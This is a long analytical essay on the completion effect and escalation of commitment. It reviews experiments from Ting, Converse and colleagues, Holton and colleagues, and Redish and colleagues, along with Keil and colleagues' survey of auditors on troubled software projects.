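The mistake Ting measured was very small. The eighth draw lost an average of 3.3 points on a price of 170. A participant who reached it and kept drawing until the ball came up would lose about 21 points on average, or 4 percent of the prize. Measured from the first paid draw, never stopping would earn about 38 points per trial, compared with 44 for stopping at the best moment.

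A participant who found the arithmetic tiresome and kept drawing would have done almost as well as one who calculated perfectly. Participants also knew the prize and the price and could count the balls, but they had to work out for themselves that the eighth draw was a bad buy, by comparing a third of 500 with 170. "Known loss" therefore means a loss they could have known about.

The points had no value either. Everyone began with 5,000 and could not exchange them for money, and Ting acknowledges that none of the tasks in the dissertation had serious consequences. Participants therefore had little to play for except the satisfaction of finding the ball. This can't explain the difference between the groups by itself, because both played for the same points. But a slight preference for finishing may have swayed people who would have chosen differently with real money at stake. The bingo cage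 experiment is good evidence that being close to finishing can influence a choice when the economics are equal, but poor evidence of how much money people would give up to finish.

The difference in winnings between the groups is a more serious problem. If the winning ball came up free on a third of 30 trials and was worth 500 points each time, the free draws brought in about 5,000 points, which would have doubled the starting stake. People often take more risks with money they have just won, so participants may have paid for extra draws because they felt rich rather than because they felt close to finishing. Ting recognised this and designed a later experiment in which nobody built up winnings. A simpler remedy would be to remove five losing balls from a cage of fifteen before the participant starts, and to tell the participant this. The participant would then be a third of the way through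 without having won anything or spent time on five draws.

### Higher prices and past spending

Ting also varied how much participants had to spend. In the "low sunk cost" version of the game, the first draw cost about 15 points instead of 38. Participants took an average of 5.30 draws in this version and 4.80 in the more expensive one. This is the opposite of the sunk-cost effect, and Ting concluded that higher sunk costs reduce escalation.

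The "high sunk cost" label is misleading, however. Participants in that version had spent more by any given draw because every earlier draw had cost more, and the next one usually did too. People buy less when the price goes up, so most of the difference in the averages could be an ordinary response to price, with no influence from past spending in either direction.

Ting's price lists do contain a better test. The expected return on a draw began at about 130 percent of its price in the expensive version and 340 percent in the cheap one, then fell in equal steps until both reached 100 percent at the seventh draw. From that draw on, prices were the same in both versions. By the end of the seventh draw, participants had spent 492 points in the expensive version and roughly 330 in the cheap one. If past spending pushes people to continue, those who had spent more should have been more likely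 to buy the eighth draw, but Ting found no significant difference. This fits Boehne and Paese's result, but it isn't decisive, because the higher prices had presumably led more people to quit before the seventh draw, which could hide a sunk-cost effect among those who remained.

Past spending may even have helped people to stop. Ting suggests that they set a mental budget for each trial and quit when it runs out. The experimenter kept showing them their total spending, which in both versions passed 500, the value of the prize, on the eighth draw. A participant who refused to spend more than the prize was worth would have stopped at the right point, even though past spending should not affect the decision.

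*Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) reports a similar reversal in a two-stage task, where participants invested and then decided whether to invest again. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. The researchers also reproduced the standard sunk-cost bias, so having unusually sensible participants would not alone explain the reversal.

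### Whether nearness works through certainty

The ten-step development suggests the best rival explanation of the completion effect, that progress lowers uncertainty. On this account, people continue near the end because they have good reason to be confident of success. An experimenter who states the remaining cost and the payoff, but not the chance of success, hasn't removed that reason.

The chance to learn more can also justify continuing early on, when the prospects look bad. Suppose a project needs another $6 million and has a 50 percent chance of being worth $10 million and a 50 percent chance of being worth nothing. Committing the whole $6 million loses $1 million on average. But if spending the first $1 million will reveal whether the project works, its backers can spend the other $5 million only if it does. Their expected gain is then 0.5 × ($10m − $5m) − $1m = $1.5m. It therefore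 makes sense to fund the first stage, even though it would not make sense to commit to finishing.

He and Mittal (2007) combined the two motives in *The Effect Of Decision Risk And Project Stage On Escalation Of Commitment*. They proposed that people put money into a new project because they need to learn about it and into a nearly finished one because they need to complete it. They expected both needs to be fairly weak halfway through, making people least inclined to commit money and most attentive to risk. In two experiments, risk did have its strongest effect on escalation when the project was about half complete.

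Ting cites this work as a challenge to the completion effect, arguing that the need for information falls as a project advances and confidence grows. But He and Mittal explained the last stage by a need for completion, not by information. Their experiments count against the idea that a motive to finish explains persistence at every stage, but not against such a motive at the end of a project, where the completion effect is supposed to operate.

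He and Mittal's account predicts that willingness to continue dips in the middle of a project, where sensitivity to risk is also greatest. If the desire to finish simply grows with progress, willingness should rise throughout, and risk should matter most at the start, when that desire is weakest. He and Mittal's results on risk fit their account. Goal substitution would predict the weak effect of risk late in a project but not the weak effect early on. Garland's straight line from 10 to 90 percent of the budget shows no dip, although spending rose along with implied progress in that experiment.

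If people continue an early project because they need information, they should also lose interest in it once they can get that information another way. For example, if they are offered a cheap independent test of whether a new engine works, they should pay for the test and put off building the aeroplane. The test is of little use to someone who wants the aeroplane finished.

Harvey and Victoravich (2009), in *The Influence of Forward-Looking Antecedents, Uncertainty, and Anticipatory Emotions on Project Escalation*, looked at confidence more directly. They varied how far a failing project had progressed and whether an alternative project was available. They then measured how uncertain people felt and their emotions about the possible outcome. Progress affected uncertainty, which in turn affected their emotions. People who felt less uncertain or more positive about the outcome were more inclined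 to keep investing.

If progress works only by lowering uncertainty, its effect should disappear when people know the odds are the same, and reverse when a late discovery creates new doubt. If engineers find a crack in the foundations of a building that is 90 percent complete, people who took its progress as a sign of safety should become as cautious as they would be about a new project. People who wanted to finish should still be inclined to continue.

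The bingo cage comes close to the first of these tests. Both groups could count ten balls and see that the next draw had a 1 in 10 chance, yet the group that had made more progress persisted a little longer. Better information can't explain this, because the free draws had not given anyone better odds. If extra winnings don't explain it either, nearness has some effect even when the uncertainty is equal. That effect is small, though, so greater confidence may produce much of the larger effect in stories about aeroplanes and buildings.

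A mistaken feeling of certainty might still explain it. Participants with free draws had watched their chance improve from 1 in 15 to 1 in 10 before they paid anything, while the others had started at 1 in 10. The same odds may have looked better to people who had seen them rise. If so, they continued because they overrated their chances, not because they wanted to finish for its own sake. Stating the odds accurately and prominently should correct an exaggerated belief, but it will do little for somebody who understands the odds and wants to finish anyway.

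Harvey and Victoravich's results don't clearly favor either explanation. Their emotional measure may have picked up part of the rival explanation, because a motive to finish would feel much like pleasure at the thought of reaching the goal. It also matters what people feel certain about. A manager can be sure that a building will be ready by June and equally sure that it will sell for less than the remaining cost. Confidence about finishing is no reason to continue without some hope of profit, so if it makes people continue anyway, the effect is goal substitution.

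### Selling the unfinished tent

People who are told what a project is worth if it stops now can still have other motives for finishing it. *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, a replication of work that Arkes published in 1996, describes one of the original experiments, in which participants read that they owned a company that had put $40,000 into a tent project. The project was 90 percent complete when a competitor released a better and cheaper product. They could invest more to finish it or give it up for $5,000. Some read that the $5,000 would come from selling the tent for scrap, and others that it would come from a roofer who could use it.

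In the scrap version, 88 percent chose to finish the tent, compared with 66 percent in the roofer version. Progress, past spending and salvage value were the same in both. Neither a wish to finish nor confidence in the project explains why it mattered who bought the leftovers. Arkes's explanation was that people dislike waste, and that selling to the roofer seemed less wasteful.

Every participant read about a project that was 90 percent complete, so the experiment can't show how reluctance to waste changes with progress. But scrapping a nearly finished tent probably seems more wasteful than scrapping a pile of uncut canvas, even if both cost the same. If so, some of the effect of nearness in the property development could come from a dislike of waste. To remove that influence, an experimenter would have to give the abandoned building an equally good use at 10 percent and at 90 percent.

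## Choosing a task because it can be finished

To isolate the motive to finish, an experimenter can leave out failing projects and offer people two ordinary tasks, one of which pays less but lets them finish something. Neither choice wastes anything, and both tasks are equally sure to pay, so people who choose the lower-paying one presumably like finishing.

Psychologists proposed such a motive long before anyone studied escalation. In 1935 Kurt Lewin argued that the need to complete a task works much like a biological need. By Ting's account of the theory, tension builds while the task is unfinished, and people want to relieve it. Clark Hull's goal-gradient hypothesis of 1932 described how animals move faster as they approach a goal. In a 2006 study, customers who would earn a reward after a certain number of purchases likewise bought more often as they got closer to it.

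Those customers may have been sensible, because they wanted the reward and each purchase brought it closer. Working harder for a good goal is different from refusing to drop a bad one, although the same motive might explain both. To study the second, researchers need a task that leaves people worse off if they finish it.

### A last step that pays less

Converse, Tsang and Hennecke ran six experiments of this kind in *The value of mere completion* (2023). Psychology of Games' *The Mere Completion Effect* (2025) illustrates the choice with an invented video game. A player is working on two chains of quests, each with six steps, and can switch between them at any time. The next step is worth 100 points in chain A and 130 in chain B. Both steps take the same time and are equally hard, and completing a chain earns no bonus.

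| Version of the choice | Chain A, 100 points | Chain B, 130 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | step 3 of 6 | step 3 of 6 |
| Reward or completion | step 6 of 6 | step 3 of 6 |

In the first version, players have no obvious reason to choose A. A few will anyway, out of carelessness or because they like that quest, so the experimenter needs to count them. The second version keeps the points and the work the same but makes A the last step of its chain. If 10 of 100 players choose A in the first version and 30 of 100 do in the second, the chance to finish has led 20 more players to give up 30 points.

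Converse and colleagues found that adding an arbitrary chance to finish made people more likely to choose the less rewarding task. The tasks differed in the rewards they brought in four experiments, and in how rewarding they were to do in the other two. The effect persisted in an experiment where participants explicitly noted the rewards of each task, so they had not simply overlooked the better offer.

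People might also have a practical reason to finish, since a completed task is one less thing to keep track of. If that explained the effect, it should be stronger in people who worry about juggling several responsibilities. Converse and colleagues measured people's usual level of concern in one test and their concern at the time in another, and did not find this pattern in either.

The sixth experiment tested the effect of being closer to the end separately from the effect of being able to reach it. When the less rewarding task was moved closer to completion, with the end still out of reach, more people chose it. When the end was within reach, even more did. The goal gradient predicts the first increase. The second suggests that the final step has an appeal of its own, although a gradient that became much steeper near the end could produce the same pattern. If the final step does have its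 own appeal, a manager should find it easier to get money to finish a project than to get the same amount to take it from 70 to 80 percent.

These experiments provide the clearest evidence that people value finishing for its own sake. But everyone who chose the less rewarding task still got something for it, and giving up part of a gain is easier than accepting a loss. They also had no bad news to ignore. The experiments therefore don't show whether the desire to finish is strong enough to make people continue a failing project.

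### What finishing is worth

*Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement* reports an experiment that measured the wish to finish in dollars. On each trial, 81 students at the University of Western Australia had two to six moves in which to reach 10 blue points and 10 green points. Each move gave them an 80 percent chance of gaining a point in one colour and a 20 percent chance of gaining one in the other. Working on the colour that was further behind raised the chance of reaching both targets, but also the chance of reaching neither. The students were paid for one trial, picked at random. They earned $10 if they had reached both targets, and between nothing and $10, depending on their group, if they had reached only one.

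For the students who earned $10 whether they reached one target or both, the second target was worth no money, and pursuing it put the $10 at risk. Yet they behaved as if reaching one target were only about 60 percent as valuable as reaching both. If reaching one was worth $10, reaching both was worth about $16.70, so they acted as if the second target would earn them nearly $7 more. In another version, students began with enough points and had to avoid falling below the targets. The figure there was about 40 percent, which implies that they valued the second target at $15.

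The money was real, though the amount was small. However, the instructions had told the students that they had two goals, and some may have pursued both because they thought the experimenter expected it. Preferences also varied, and when the task was to gain points, a few students valued the first target more than the payments justified.

Even a name can give people something to finish. Quartz's *People have an irrational need to complete “sets” of things* describes a field study with the Canadian Red Cross, which asked people to donate up to six items. When the charity presented the six as a "Global Survival Kit", 21 percent of donors gave all six, compared with 5 percent when it presented them simply as gifts. These donors were not making a mistake, even though their end point came from the name the charity chose.

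People may like finishing a task because it relieves the tension that Lewin described or because they enjoy it. *The One-Away Effect* (Ruan, Polman and Tanner, 2023) found evidence of enjoyment in a study of loyalty cards. A full card earns a free coffee, while a card one stamp short earns nothing until its owner gets another stamp. The full card should therefore be worth more, but participants valued the unfinished one more. Ruan and colleagues concluded that people look forward to completing the card, which they can no longer do once it is full. If finishing only relieved tension, people would have little reason to prefer the unfinished card.

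Nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict who will show the effect. In *Origins of Mere Completion*, a master's thesis at the University of Virginia, Shannon (2026) gave the same people both versions of the choice, one with rewards alone and one with a chance to finish. In both experiments, people chose the less rewarding option more often when they had a chance to finish. The first experiment also measured how far people feel controlled by outside pressures and rewards, and the second measured how readily they let go of goals. Neither trait reliably predicted the size of the effect.

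Shannon found no link between difficulty letting go of goals and fondness for finishing, though one would expect the two to go together. They may be separate tendencies, in which case a taste for finishing small tasks wouldn't help much in predicting who will refuse to cancel a dam. But a failure to find a link is weak evidence that none exists, and Shannon suspected that the measures were partly to blame. The thesis goes on to develop a 20-item questionnaire that separately measures how much unfinished tasks bother people and how much satisfaction they expect from completing them.

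### Mugs and chocolate bars

Ting instead proposed that people persist near the end because the prize comes to seem more valuable. To test this, Ting offered 151 students a coffee mug if they solved enough word problems. They began with 40 anagrams, some easy and some nearly impossible. Ting put three groups at different distances from the prize by varying the number of easy anagrams and the number of answers needed for a mug. The students then worked on a word-search puzzle for as long as they liked.

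| Starting position | Answers still needed | Time on the puzzle | Students who reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the mug | 19.6 | 13.4 minutes | 32% |
| In between | 12.3 | 15.8 minutes | 60% |
| Near the mug | 9.9 | 17.5 minutes | 66% |

Students who started closer to earning the mug kept going longer, but they also had better reason to. The group furthest from the mug had to find about 20 of the puzzle's 30 hidden animal names, and the nearest group only 10. A student who cared only about the mug and the time it took would also have given up sooner with 20 names to find than with 10. The experiment shows students working harder for a goal that was worth having, and Ting acknowledged that it could not show whether anyone had persisted irrationally.

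Before the puzzle, Ting asked the students to draw a rectangle representing the mug, on the theory that people draw valuable things larger. The rectangles averaged 11.3 square inches in the furthest group and 14.4 in the nearest. After Ting accounted for rectangle size, the link between starting position and time on the puzzle was no longer statistically significant, and Ting concluded that the mug's increased value fully explained the persistence. But the estimated effect of starting position fell only from 2.33 minutes to 1.68, so even if rectangle size does measure value, it explains little more than a quarter of the effect.

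In the next experiment, Ting measured value in dollars. Students had to solve either 20 or 25 anagrams to win a large chocolate bar, and would otherwise get a small one. After a first round of 30 anagrams, they named a selling price for each bar, with an incentive to answer honestly. Those who needed 20 asked for $2.33 for the large bar and $1.28 for the small one. Those who needed 25 asked for $2.25 and $1.40. The price gap was significantly wider for students closer to the goal, but neither bar's price differed significantly between the groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether the large bar gained value, the small one lost it, or both.

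A follow-up with 36 participants, who could name any price, found a clearer difference for the large bar. Those nearer the goal wanted $2.50 for it, and the others wanted $1.83. The two groups priced the small bar about the same, at $1.64 and $1.59. This fits the idea that a prize gains value as it gets nearer, but not Ting's further suggestion that people come to value the alternative less.

Ting also included two unsolvable strings of letters in the second round of anagrams. In the larger experiment, students close to the goal spent 1.72 minutes on them, compared with 1.33 for the rest. Ting regarded this extra time as irrational, because other anagrams were available and anyone could skip. But the students could not know that the strings were unsolvable, so spending another 23 seconds on them is very different from funding a project after learning that it will fail.

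### The half-filled net

In a better test, people would have a good reason to abandon their goal, and researchers would calculate when they should. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) did this with a fishing game. Thirty participants in Oxford filled on-screen nets with octopus, crab or fish. On each turn they saw how much of each they could take and chose one. A net could hold only one kind of seafood, so a player who switched from crab to octopus lost all the crab. A full net earned 25 pence and a partly filled net earned nothing. Turns were limited, so spending them on a poor net left fewer for other nets.

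The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn. On any turn, each also had a 10 percent chance of jumping up and a 10 percent chance of dropping sharply. Suppose a net holds 40 units and already contains 30 of crab. If the player can take 4 units of crab or 12 of octopus per turn, finishing the net with crab will take three turns and filling an empty net with octopus will take four, so the player should continue with crab. If the crab offer falls to 1, finishing will take ten turns, so the player should empty the net and switch to octopus.

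Since real offers kept changing, Holton and colleagues wrote a computer model that simulated many possible futures for each choice to estimate how long the net would take to fill. The model provided a nearly optimal choice on every turn, and it already allowed for a fuller net needing less work. Participants' choices resembled the model's more than any simpler strategy's, but people were too reluctant to give up their current net. The fuller the net, the more reluctant they were, even after the researchers accounted for the benefits of switching.

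Of the experiments on mere completion and the goal gradient, this one comes closest to the problem of stopping a bad project. Participants kept going when they would have earned more by quitting, and they did this more as they got nearer to finishing. Low remaining cost can't explain this. But the experiment doesn't separate progress from past effort, because a fuller net has usually taken more turns. Some players may also have overestimated the chance that a collapsed offer would recover, especially when one good offer could complete a nearly full net.

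The researchers suspected that players stopped paying attention to alternatives. In a separate session, they flashed pictures of the three animals for half a second before each decision and asked participants to click where each had appeared. People were more accurate for the animal they were currently collecting, and their accuracy improved the longer they had been collecting it, even though they knew the test did not affect the game. Those with the greatest accuracy advantage for their current animal also tended to persist too long, with a correlation of 0.50. As a net filled up, people's choices were influenced less by a collapse in the current offer or by a tempting alternative, but the alternative's influence declined faster.

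This suggests that people may also persist near the end because they are so absorbed in a task that they hardly consider alternatives. Someone who badly wants to finish, by contrast, may look at a better alternative and turn it down. Inattention can't easily explain why Converse and colleagues' participants preferred the task they could finish even after noting what both tasks paid. It could still matter in longer projects, where nobody puts the alternatives side by side.

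Brain scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down at the front of the brain, tracked a player's progress even between decisions. Players whose activity tracked progress more strongly also persisted more. Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 23 people with brain damage. The five with damage in this region persisted less than the other patients and needed about 0.8 fewer turns to fill each net. Five people is a very small group, but the result suggests that the region helps cause the persistence and that the persistence was costing players money.

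People's reluctance to abandon a goal may not come entirely from being near the end. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes a study in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs of each either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to stick with their choice once they saw the costs, although they had not yet invested anything or made any progress. People who fill nets may also be attached to a goal simply because they picked it, so only the part of their reluctance that grows as the net fills can count as a completion effect.

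The same review argues that stubbornness often helps people outside the laboratory. Someone who decides in the morning to cook lasagne can shop for the ingredients without reconsidering every other meal, and is less likely to give in to a takeaway on the way home. Constantly re-examining a goal takes effort and makes it harder for other people to plan around it. Sticking with a goal may therefore be a reasonable habit, even though it costs players a few pence in a fishing game.

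### Ten seconds left

To separate the effect of past effort from that of remaining effort, an experimenter can compare subjects who have the same amount left to do but have already done different amounts. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in mice, rats and people in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. The rodents moved around a circuit of four feeding sites, each with its own flavour of food, and the people moved through four galleries of videos. In one version, which *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* describes, people had 30 minutes to collect four-second clips, each of which appeared only after a download bar finished.

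The wait for each reward was random, from 1 to 30 seconds, and the subjects could quit partway through and move on. For example, a subject 5 seconds into a 15-second delay has the same 10 seconds left as one 15 seconds into a 25-second delay, and both will receive the same reward. In all three species, those who had already waited longer were more likely to stay. A shorter remaining wait also made them more likely to stay, and the effect of each wait depended on the length of the other.

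Redish and colleagues regard the influence of time already spent as a sunk-cost effect. But the two subjects also differ in how much of the wait they have completed, since one is a third of the way through and the other is 60 percent of the way. Subjects in the bingo-cage experiment similarly had equal distances left and unequal distances covered, and Ting attributed the result to progress. Those subjects gave up nothing to make progress, but in the waiting task each second used up time that the subject could have spent on other rewards. Either the lost time or the progress could therefore have made subjects stay.

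Another of Redish and colleagues' results supports the progress explanation. In many versions of the task, subjects saw the length of the wait and decided whether to accept it, and the countdown started only once they accepted. Time spent deciding was as irrecoverable as time spent waiting, but it had no effect on whether they quit later. *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* reports the same pattern in mice. If subjects simply hated to waste time they had already spent, both kinds of time should have made them less likely to quit. Redish and colleagues suggest that sunk costs build up only after a commitment. Subjects may also have responded to the countdown getting closer to zero, which happened only while they waited. An experimenter could test this by showing someone who has not waited a download bar that starts at 60 percent,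 with 10 seconds to go.

The subjects also chose which waits to accept, which complicates the result. A mouse that accepts a 25-second delay may be hungrier than one that accepts 15 seconds, and so more likely to stay regardless of how long it has already waited. Ott and colleagues raised this objection and built a simulation to support it. When Redish and colleagues made the simulated subjects accept every offer, the difference in motivation shrank but the apparent sunk-cost effect did not. They traced the effect to other assumptions in the simulation, including a threshold that made quitting harder as time passed. This weakens the objection considerably, though a simulation can't establish how hungry the real mice were.

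The waiting task also provides evidence about sticking with bad choices, because subjects sometimes accepted waits longer than their usual limit for a reward. A rat that normally refused to wait more than 18 seconds for a flavour would occasionally accept 25. Time already spent made the most difference while the remaining wait was still longer than the subject's usual limit. Once the remaining wait fell below that limit, the reward was worth waiting for anyway, and time already spent made little difference. This pattern was clear in all the rodent data and in two of the three sets of human data.

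## Software projects said to be nearly done

The download bar in the waiting task showed people how long they had left. Managers of software projects have to rely on estimates, usually from the people doing the work, so a project can look nearly done when it isn't.

California's child support system shows how long a troubled project can last. According to Keil and colleagues, the state began it in 1992 under a $75.5 million contract and expected it by September 1995. The project soon went over budget. In April 1997, a state assembly committee asked how bad it had to become before officials would consider ending it. The state's chief information officer cancelled it that November, after $100 million in direct spending.

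### A survey of auditors

To find out how common such cases are, Keil and colleagues wrote to 2,231 members of a professional association for information systems auditors, who watch projects closely but whose careers seldom depend on whether a project succeeds. A random 70 percent received a form about escalation, which asked them to choose a troubled project that had kept receiving time or money when, in their view, someone should have stopped or redirected it. The others received the same questions about a completed project that had gone so smoothly that they never thought anyone should stop or redirect it. The researchers got back 422 forms about escalation and 157 about smooth projects, and used 322 projects in their statistical models.

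The more experienced auditors said that 38 percent of their last five projects had escalated. Answers to other questions were similar, and the researchers concluded that 30 to 40 percent of software projects escalate to some degree. On average, an escalated project went on for 21 months after the auditor thought it should have changed course or ended. Only 23 percent of the escalated projects were completed and successful, compared with 84 percent of the others. Still, those successes suggest that some managers may have been right to continue and the auditors wrong.

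Keil and colleagues then compared four explanations of escalation. Two, self-justification and prospect theory, also appear in research on sunk costs. The third, agency theory, concerns managers who know more than their superiors and have interests of their own, such as protecting their reputations. The fourth, approach-avoidance theory, treats the decision as a conflict between forces that drive people to continue and forces that hold them back. The researchers measured one driving force, nearness to the goal, and called it the completion effect.

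The researchers asked the auditors whether the main decision maker had shown certain attitudes or behaviour. Two questions measured the completion effect, asking whether the decision maker's attitude had been "we have come too far to quit now" and whether it had been "we are so close to the end of the project, we should keep going". The researchers built a separate model for each theory, adding only project size, and tested how well each model distinguished escalated projects from the rest.

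| Theory | What auditors reported about the decision maker | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Escalated projects classified correctly | Other projects classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach-avoidance | Spoke of being near the end or having come too far | 21.3 (8.1 to 53.8) | 77% | 71% |
| Agency | Hid, distorted or softened bad news | 7.3 (2.5 to 21.1) | 78% | 72% |
| Agency | Had personal reasons to continue or to fear bad news | 3.7 (1.2 to 11.5) | same model | same model |
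| Prospect | Referred to past spending | 4.2 (2.1 to 8.2) | 85% | 37% |
| Self-justification | Would lose face by stopping | 3.6 (1.5 to 8.4) | 84% | 40% |
| Self-justification | Started, supported or was closely involved in the project | 1.2 (0.5 to 2.8) | same model | same model |

### What an odds ratio of 21 means

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 20 of 100 projects escalate, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both. The interval from 8.1 to 53.8 is wide, so the survey gives only a rough estimate of the association's size, but all of it is far above 1.

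Keil and colleagues wrote that the completion effect raised the chances of escalation "by 21 times". The odds rose by that factor, but how much the probability rose depends on what it was initially.

| Probability of escalation without the completion attitudes | Probability with them, at an odds ratio of 21.3 | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 7.0 |
| 20% | 84% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 96% | 1.9 |

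Even so, the association is large, and the classification results support it. The completion model correctly classified 75.5 percent of the projects, including 71 percent of those that had not escalated. About 73 percent of the projects had escalated, so guessing "escalated" every time would have been almost as accurate overall, but it would have misclassified every project that had not escalated. On projects that the researchers had set aside for testing, the model correctly classified 72 percent of the escalated projects and 81 percent of the others.

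The agency model did just as well on the original projects but worse on the test projects, where it recognised only 60 percent of the smooth ones. However, the test included only about 20 smooth projects, so the two models differed by just five projects. The survey gives little reason to think that nearness to completion predicts escalation better than hidden bad news does.

A manager who used the completion model to detect escalating projects would also get many false warnings. Suppose 35 of a company's 100 projects are escalating. At the survey's rates, the model would flag 27 of those and 19 of the other 65, so about four in ten warnings would be wrong.

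### How much of the 21 belongs to sunk cost

The gap between the odds ratios for completion (21.3) and sunk cost (4.2) is partly a result of how the researchers scored the answers. They used a single question for sunk cost but averaged two for completion, so the ratio of 21.3 compares a manager who showed both completion attitudes with one who showed neither. In a model of this kind, showing only one of the two attitudes multiplies the odds by the square root of 21.3, or about 4.6, which is close to the ratio for sunk cost.

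Keil and colleagues also started with two questions about sunk cost. They dropped the one about "too much invested to quit" because its answers were too closely correlated with the answers about completion, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Answers to the remaining sunk-cost question still had a correlation of 0.51 with those about completion. The overlap isn't surprising, since a manager who says "we have come too far to quit now" could mean how much of the project is done or how much money has been spent.

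The completion model did not include a measure of sunk cost, so some of its odds ratio may reflect past spending. Putting both influences in one model could have shown what each adds. The researchers acknowledged that auditors might have inferred one from the other and called for more work on how the two are related. They also warned against reading their results as proof that one theory of escalation is better than another.

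### Projects nobody wanted to stop

The choice of comparison projects is a bigger problem than the overlap. When a project runs smoothly, nobody has to argue for continuing it, so managers have little reason to say that they are too close to the end to stop, even though they may be just as close and just as eager to finish.

This could produce a large odds ratio even if nearness influenced no one. For example, if managers talk about being near the end in 60 percent of troubled projects, whether those projects continue or stop, and in 7 percent of smooth ones, the odds are 1.5 and about 0.075, a ratio of about 20. A researcher who compared only these two groups would find a strong association between such talk and escalation, although the talk did not affect what managers decided.

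The same objection applies to remarks about past spending, so it doesn't favour either explanation. To learn what influences the decision, a researcher would need to compare two groups of troubled projects, those that managers continued and those they stopped or redirected in good time. If claims that the project was nearly done were much more common in the first group, that would be better evidence of a completion effect.

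The survey also relied on auditors' memories of other people's motives. An auditor who knows that a project went badly may find it easy to recall excuses for continuing it, and the form introduced the questions as a list of "problems". Keil and colleagues recognised this danger but argued that auditors had not simply attributed every problem to the troubled projects, because about half a dozen of the measures showed no significant difference between the two groups. The results also followed the same pattern whether auditors had been closely or loosely involved and whether they had joined early or late. This makes the answers more credible as descriptions of what managers said, but it doesn't show that those remarks reflected the managers' motives.

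The researchers also did not use the actual degree of completion, so a project that a manager called nearly finished might have been half done. The survey therefore associates escalation with claims that a project is nearly finished, but does not show whether projects that really are nearly finished escalate more.

### When the experimenter sets the degree of completion

A role-playing experiment avoids most of these difficulties, because the experimenter decides how far the project has advanced. Keil, Truex and Mixon (1995), in *The effects of sunk cost and project completion*, asked business students whether they would keep funding an information technology project with uncertain prospects. The researchers varied how much money had already been spent, how complete the project was and whether the students had an alternative course of action.

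Students were more willing to continue when more money had gone into the project and when it was closer to completion. Money therefore had its own effect, separate from progress, unlike in Conlon and Garland's experiments. In the later survey paper, Keil and colleagues wrote that the two sets of experiments gave opposite results on which influence is stronger, and they treated the question as unresolved.

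The students cited sunk cost more than completion as a reason to continue. People may respond to nearness without mentioning it, or they may think that "we have already spent so much" sounds like a better argument than "we are almost there". Either possibility is a problem for the survey, which inferred managers' motives from their remarks. The auditors, by contrast, reported the "come too far" attitude in 56 percent of projects and a reference to past investment in 41 percent.

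Wang and Keil (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*, combined 20 experiments and found a large sunk-cost effect that was stronger for information technology projects than for others. This is evidence that past spending contributes to escalation in software projects, but part of the effect could be a completion effect, as in other meta-analyses of sunk cost.

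The alternative made students less inclined to escalate. Keil and Mixon (1993) had already reported preliminary signs in *Laboratory Studies of IS Failure as Escalating Commitment* that an alternative course of action affected willingness to continue. An alternative could have this effect by shifting attention. A manager with only one project to consider chooses between finishing and giving up, which sounds like failure, but a second project gives the manager something else to do with the money.

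A student who changed course when offered an alternative may have been responding sensibly to a better use of the money, with no bias to overcome. Suppose finishing a project costs $1 million and will bring in $1.2 million. Finishing earns $0.2 million, so it is better than doing nothing. But if the company has only $1 million and could earn $2 million by spending it on another project, it should stop the first one, however close that is to completion.

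An alternative investment can help stop a project that is 90 percent complete. In a separate experiment, decision makers stopped at that point when they had an alternative, but there was also a large loss and weak monitoring, so it is hard to say how much the alternative would have done alone.

### Ninety percent complete for half the project

In all these experiments, the experimenter decided how complete the project was, so the figure given to participants was accurate. Managers of real software projects can't assume that the figures they receive are accurate. Programmers' estimates of how much they have finished tend to climb steadily to about 90 percent and then hardly move. Writers on software management call this the "90% complete" syndrome. Keil and colleagues cite the software engineer Fred Brooks, who wrote in 1975 that teams sometimes report a project as 90 percent complete for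 half of its duration.

Part of the reason is that software is invisible. Anyone can see that a house has no roof, but a program that lacks something just as important may look finished. Programmers can count the parts they have written without knowing how much work it will take to make them run together. They may then report in good faith that the project is 90 percent done, and discover new work about as fast as they complete the old.

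A hypothetical project shows how reports of near-completion can affect the decision to continue or stop. The project will take 20 months and cost $0.5 million a month, or $10 million in all. The system will be worth $4 million if finished and nothing if abandoned. Reported progress reaches 90 percent in month 10 and then rises slowly. The fourth column gives the remaining cost that a manager would calculate from reported progress and spending so far.

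| Month | Reported completion | True share of total cost spent | Remaining cost implied by the report | True remaining cost | Right decision on the true figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 25% | $3.1m | $7.5m | Stop |
| 10 | 90% | 50% | $0.6m | $5.0m | Stop |
| 15 | 95% | 75% | $0.4m | $2.5m | Finish |

If a manager believes the report in month 5 or month 10, they will continue the project, because the implied remaining cost is below $4 million. The true remaining cost is above $4 million, so they should stop. After month 12, the true remaining cost falls below $4 million, and they should continue. By the time anyone notices that the last tenth of the work is taking as long as the first nine-tenths, it may be too late to save money by stopping.

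This manager has no particular wish to finish and ignores past spending, but bad estimates are enough to keep the project going. An auditor looking back would have seen a failing project whose manager kept insisting that the end was near, and would have ticked the completion box. The average escalated project in the survey lasted another 21 months after the auditor thought it should have changed course, so some managers who said the end was near were probably wrong.

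The remedy depends on why managers continue. An independent estimate of the cost to finish should change their decision if they have misjudged the remaining work, but managers who want to finish for its own sake will accept the estimate and carry on. A company could test this by giving independent estimates to a random half of the managers whose projects have stalled at 90 percent, then comparing how many in each half still ask for money.

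When a project has been reported as 90 percent complete for several months, its manager has good reason to distrust the figure, even without outside help. Someone who keeps quoting it may have stopped looking for evidence against it, or may know it is false.

### Hiding bad news near the end

In *The Consequences of Completion*, Jensen and colleagues linked high project completion to hiding bad news, based on one qualitative and two quantitative studies. *The psychology of project termination* restates their conclusion as a gradual process in which decision makers conceal more as the end approaches.

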